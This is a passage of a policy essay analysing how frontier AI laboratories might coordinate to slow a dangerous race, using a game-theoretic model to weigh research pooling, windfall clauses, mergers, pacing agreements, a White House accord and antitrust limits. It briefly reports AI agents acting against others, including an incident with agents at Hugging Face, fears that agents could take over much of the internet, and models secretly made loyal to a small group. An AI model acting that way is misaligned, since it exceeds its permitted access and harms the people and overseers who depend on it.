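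People usually defend openness on the grounds that it speeds up research, and it may still speed up each finding. Gan's model leaves out this gain because it averages the laboratories' contributions, so three laboratories that share everything advance no faster than one would alone. If pooling saved duplicated work, the laboratories would have to cut their research further to keep to the slower pace, which in the model they would want to do.

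In practice, pooling would be less complete. With Gan's κ, a laboratory one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if it had no lead. A six-month lead, the length of time DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers, raises the chance to 44 per cent. Even a fairly short delay in publication therefore restores part of the contest.

Private research is harder to deal with because a laboratory could publish a hundred findings and withhold the one that mattered, so members would need to let somebody inspect their internal work. Partial sharing might be worse than none. In Armstrong's model, teams take bigger risks when sharing narrows the gap between them but doesn't remove the prize for being ahead.

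Gan leaves out foreign rivals. A developer abroad could read everything the pool published, add its own private work and overtake all the members, who would then have a reason to race against a competitor they had helped. The members could share only with one another, but the work would have to stay secret even when researchers changed jobs.

The model also leaves out criminals, because the only danger it includes is an AI out of control. A published method for making AI models better at finding security flaws would help anyone with enough chips, including criminals, even if the laboratories moved slowly. Closing the pool also reduces this danger, but developers outside it could still race. Complete openness does most to end the race, but a closed pool is better at preventing misuse, so no single rule about publication is best for both.

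Finally, laboratories in the model give up nothing extra by contributing. A real laboratory would give up computing power that could have served customers, so it would be tempted to free ride, like Bob and Sally with their radio station. In a period as dangerous as Gan assumes, too little capability research would not be much of a loss, but too little safety research would be serious because the whole benefit of delay comes from it. A pool would probably have to require contributions from its members, such as a fixed share of their computing power for joint safety work.

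### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader may be willing to share some of its work if a competitor gives something up in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper about rival states, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the side that is behind stays out of the most dangerous research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. Protection from allies also explains some of that restraint, and critics of the treaty think civilian help has spread weapons technology.

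Paying the follower in cash would be simpler than sharing knowledge, but it tends to fail. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the follower can no longer threaten to race, and the payments will stop. The follower can foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader always has a reason to keep its side of the deal. Sharing also keeps the two from making the same discoveries twice and helps the follower avoid mistakes the leader has already made.

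The bargain depends on how far the rival is behind the leader. When small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the rival to stay out only if the rival is far enough behind. When small advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the rival has to be close enough to make the leader want a deal. Sometimes the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager found that such bargains could hold even when neither side could monitor the other perfectly. They suggest that in practice the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date.

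Among companies, the most likely candidates for such a deal are the makers of open-weight models, which trail the leaders by months. A leader could offer them its older training methods if they agreed not to train models above a certain level. If this reduced a three-way race to a two-way race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53 per cent on Gan's figures. But Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so neither is the follower, and a deal with the companies behind them would leave the race between the two unchanged. Unlike a state, a company that rewards a competitor for staying out of a market is also likely to face an antitrust case.

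### Promises about the end of the race

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, cares about safety, and comes close to building AGI first, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The charter leaves the details to later agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

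If OpenAI kept this promise, it would end the contest at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and the founders of these companies mostly started them because they distrusted one another. The promise is also hard to apply when two laboratories are about equally close, because each can say that the other should assist. And a laboratory that expects help once it is clearly ahead has more reason to get clearly ahead, so the clause could make the last stretch more competitive unless the winner also promised something to its helpers. OpenAI has given no public sign of using the clause. It probably came closest in 2023, when its board discussed merging with Anthropic.

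Under a *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of world economic output. This would reduce what a company gains by winning the race without restricting the race itself. The 1 per cent threshold is now over $1 trillion a year, so a company could sign without giving up anything it expects to earn soon.

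In Gan's model, the clause lowers π. Halving π cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent, but the winner would have to give away two thirds of the contested prize to do this. Splitting half of the prize equally among the three laboratories would have the same effect, because each would then have less to gain by winning and more to lose in a disaster. Sharing the money with rivals would therefore slow the race more per dollar than giving it all to charity, although charity may be a better use of the money.

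Bova, Müller and Harack added a windfall clause to Armstrong's model and found that companies would often gain by agreeing to it, and more often when the race was more dangerous. It would be hard to make a winner pay, because a company with power over everyone else could ignore the contract. The clause also does not limit that power.

OpenAI's history shows that a company under pressure to raise money can remove a limit on investors' returns before it takes effect. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the limits when it restructured in 2025. Altman explained that they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. That is a reasonable account of why the limits had become less important.

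### One project instead of several

If the laboratories merged into one project, *N* would be 1 and Gan's condition would become *V* = *r*, the same as under a common rule. The project would have no contest to win and no other laboratory to leave the danger to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with a great deal of uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably be harmful on balance.

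Forethought accepts that one project would mean less racing among Western companies. But teams inside the project could still race one another, and governments could slow separate companies by regulating them. Security would not necessarily improve. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more determined thieves. China might respond by merging its laboratories. Slowing down at the crucial time would also be politically harder for a project that governments had created to beat China.

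The main objection is that the project would concentrate power. With no competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly made its models loyal to a small group. Designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and resell the models. But a project that had become very powerful could cancel these checks, whereas competitors limit one another without needing anyone's permission. The objection is strong, and it applies equally to a single company that wins the race.

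Merging would also end any competition over safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how such competition can reward a contribution. When new employees tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is real but points out that applicants may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a company has to race to lead this kind of competition. Amodei acknowledges the tension and says the approach works to some extent from second place.

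Companies can also pool only part of their research. In 1987, 14 American chip makers set up Sematech, a research consortium partly funded by the government. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that it cut its members' total research spending by roughly $300 million, which suggests that they had stopped duplicating some of each other's work. Sematech came to focus on manufacturing equipment and standards, while its members kept competing over their chips. AI developers might share safety methods through a similar body, since doing so need not help a rival win.

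### Common limits on speed

The proposals closest to Gan's common rule come from the laboratories. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

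He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model fits this fairly well. In the model, a common rule that delays the end by no more than a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. That reduction is about two fifths of what an unlimited delay would achieve.

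Of the three steps, only the agreements on pace directly affect the race. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise, but they don't limit anyone's speed. The law that Amodei proposed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* wouldn't either. It would require outside tests of models above a certain amount of computing power and let the government block a release, but a laboratory could still use the blocked model to build the next one. In November Amodei added speed limits on recursive self-improvement to his principles for legislation, and those limits would cover this case.

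One laboratory acting alone would achieve much less. In Gan's model, if it cut its capability research to 10 per cent of its computing power, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 46 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 68 per cent. The laboratory would finish nearly ten months after its rivals, so its chance of winning would fall from 33 to about 20 per cent. If it cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, but its own chance of winning would be about 1 per cent. Cutting that far would substantially benefit everyone else, but would mean giving up far more than most shareholders would accept.

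Gan finds that a voluntary pledge by all the laboratories to slow down would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up again. This situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But Gan's model has each laboratory choose one speed and keep it, so none can punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and a voluntary slowdown sometimes holds. Evaluators therefore matter more than one would conclude from Gan's figures.

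Researchers, lawmakers and laboratory heads have supported a common slowdown. In July, researchers at the leading laboratories signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop the tools for one (Fortune, 2026). The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on laboratories to work together on pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind welcomed Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected the idea. OpenAI has since offered access to independent evaluators, but it also argues in its policy blueprint that democratic governments, not any single laboratory, should decide the pace. OpenAI may hold that view sincerely and still find it convenient while its government refuses to act.

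### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the main terms. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will assess it. An independent board committee will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards.

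Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and no supervising agency. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that it doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories left open the possibility of making the steps law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early 2027, based on the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive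 Orders* (2026).

The accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Each laboratory gains as much by hurrying as it did before, and would even if the four steps were compulsory.

Better audits could still reduce the danger. If every laboratory used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would respond by racing harder. This reduction is slightly larger than one laboratory would achieve by almost stopping its capability research. But nothing in the accord requires a company to devote more to safety. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the laboratories would go faster, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

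The companies also do not have to publish what the auditors find, although results that rivals could see would help each company judge whether it was safe to slow down. The regular meetings may matter more than the audits if they lead the companies to share safety tests and methods they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### Competition law

American law makes some of these arrangements risky. Courts treat certain agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, meaning they do not consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing benefits against harms. Lawfare warns that if a court saw a joint pause as a restriction on output, the companies could not defend it by showing that it made AI safer.

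The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Lawfare discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model. The other developers are notified and pause similar work until the danger has been investigated and reduced.

The law treats research partnerships more leniently than agreements to slow development. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as only partial for a slowdown and suggests that companies involve the government and seek a legal exemption. In Gan's model, however, complete pooling of research would slow the laboratories as much as an agreed limit would.

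Unclear rules also discourage cooperation that is probably legal. According to Just Security, company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems because of this uncertainty, and employees of leading developers often privately give it as a main reason for not collaborating more. It may also be an excuse for companies that would rather not share. Clear guidance from regulators would take few resources and would show which companies were really willing to share.

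### The cartel objection

Competition law exists because companies that agree not to compete usually benefit at their customers' expense. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit established companies in this way, because they could afford the testing and paperwork while newcomers and makers of open models could not. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

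Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, even though Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and wants rules to change it. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning and doubts that the industry should police itself.

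These critics are right about the incentives. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would let the leaders earn money from their current models for longer and delay paying for new ones. The critics' argument is weaker against a rule that the government writes and enforces, with evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Amodei's June proposal, would also exempt most small developers, though it would apply to a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

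A conventional cartel raises prices by selling less. In Gan's model, laboratories that cut capability research have more computing power left to serve customers with existing AI systems. That could make those systems cheaper, though customers would wait longer for better ones. But Gan's model does not include prices, so we cannot conclude from it that customers would gain, and Gan does not conclude that an antitrust exemption for agreements to cut research would be harmless. Any exemption could cover agreements on research speed and safety standards while leaving price agreements illegal.

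Who benefits depends heavily on the kind of limit. If every company may improve its models only at a certain rate, the leader keeps its lead. If no company may exceed a certain level of capability until it can show that doing so is safe, the leaders have to wait at that level while the rest catch up. Amodei's speed limits are closer to the first kind. If Anthropic supported the second kind while it was ahead, it would be offering to give up its lead, which a company trying to form a cartel would be unlikely to do.
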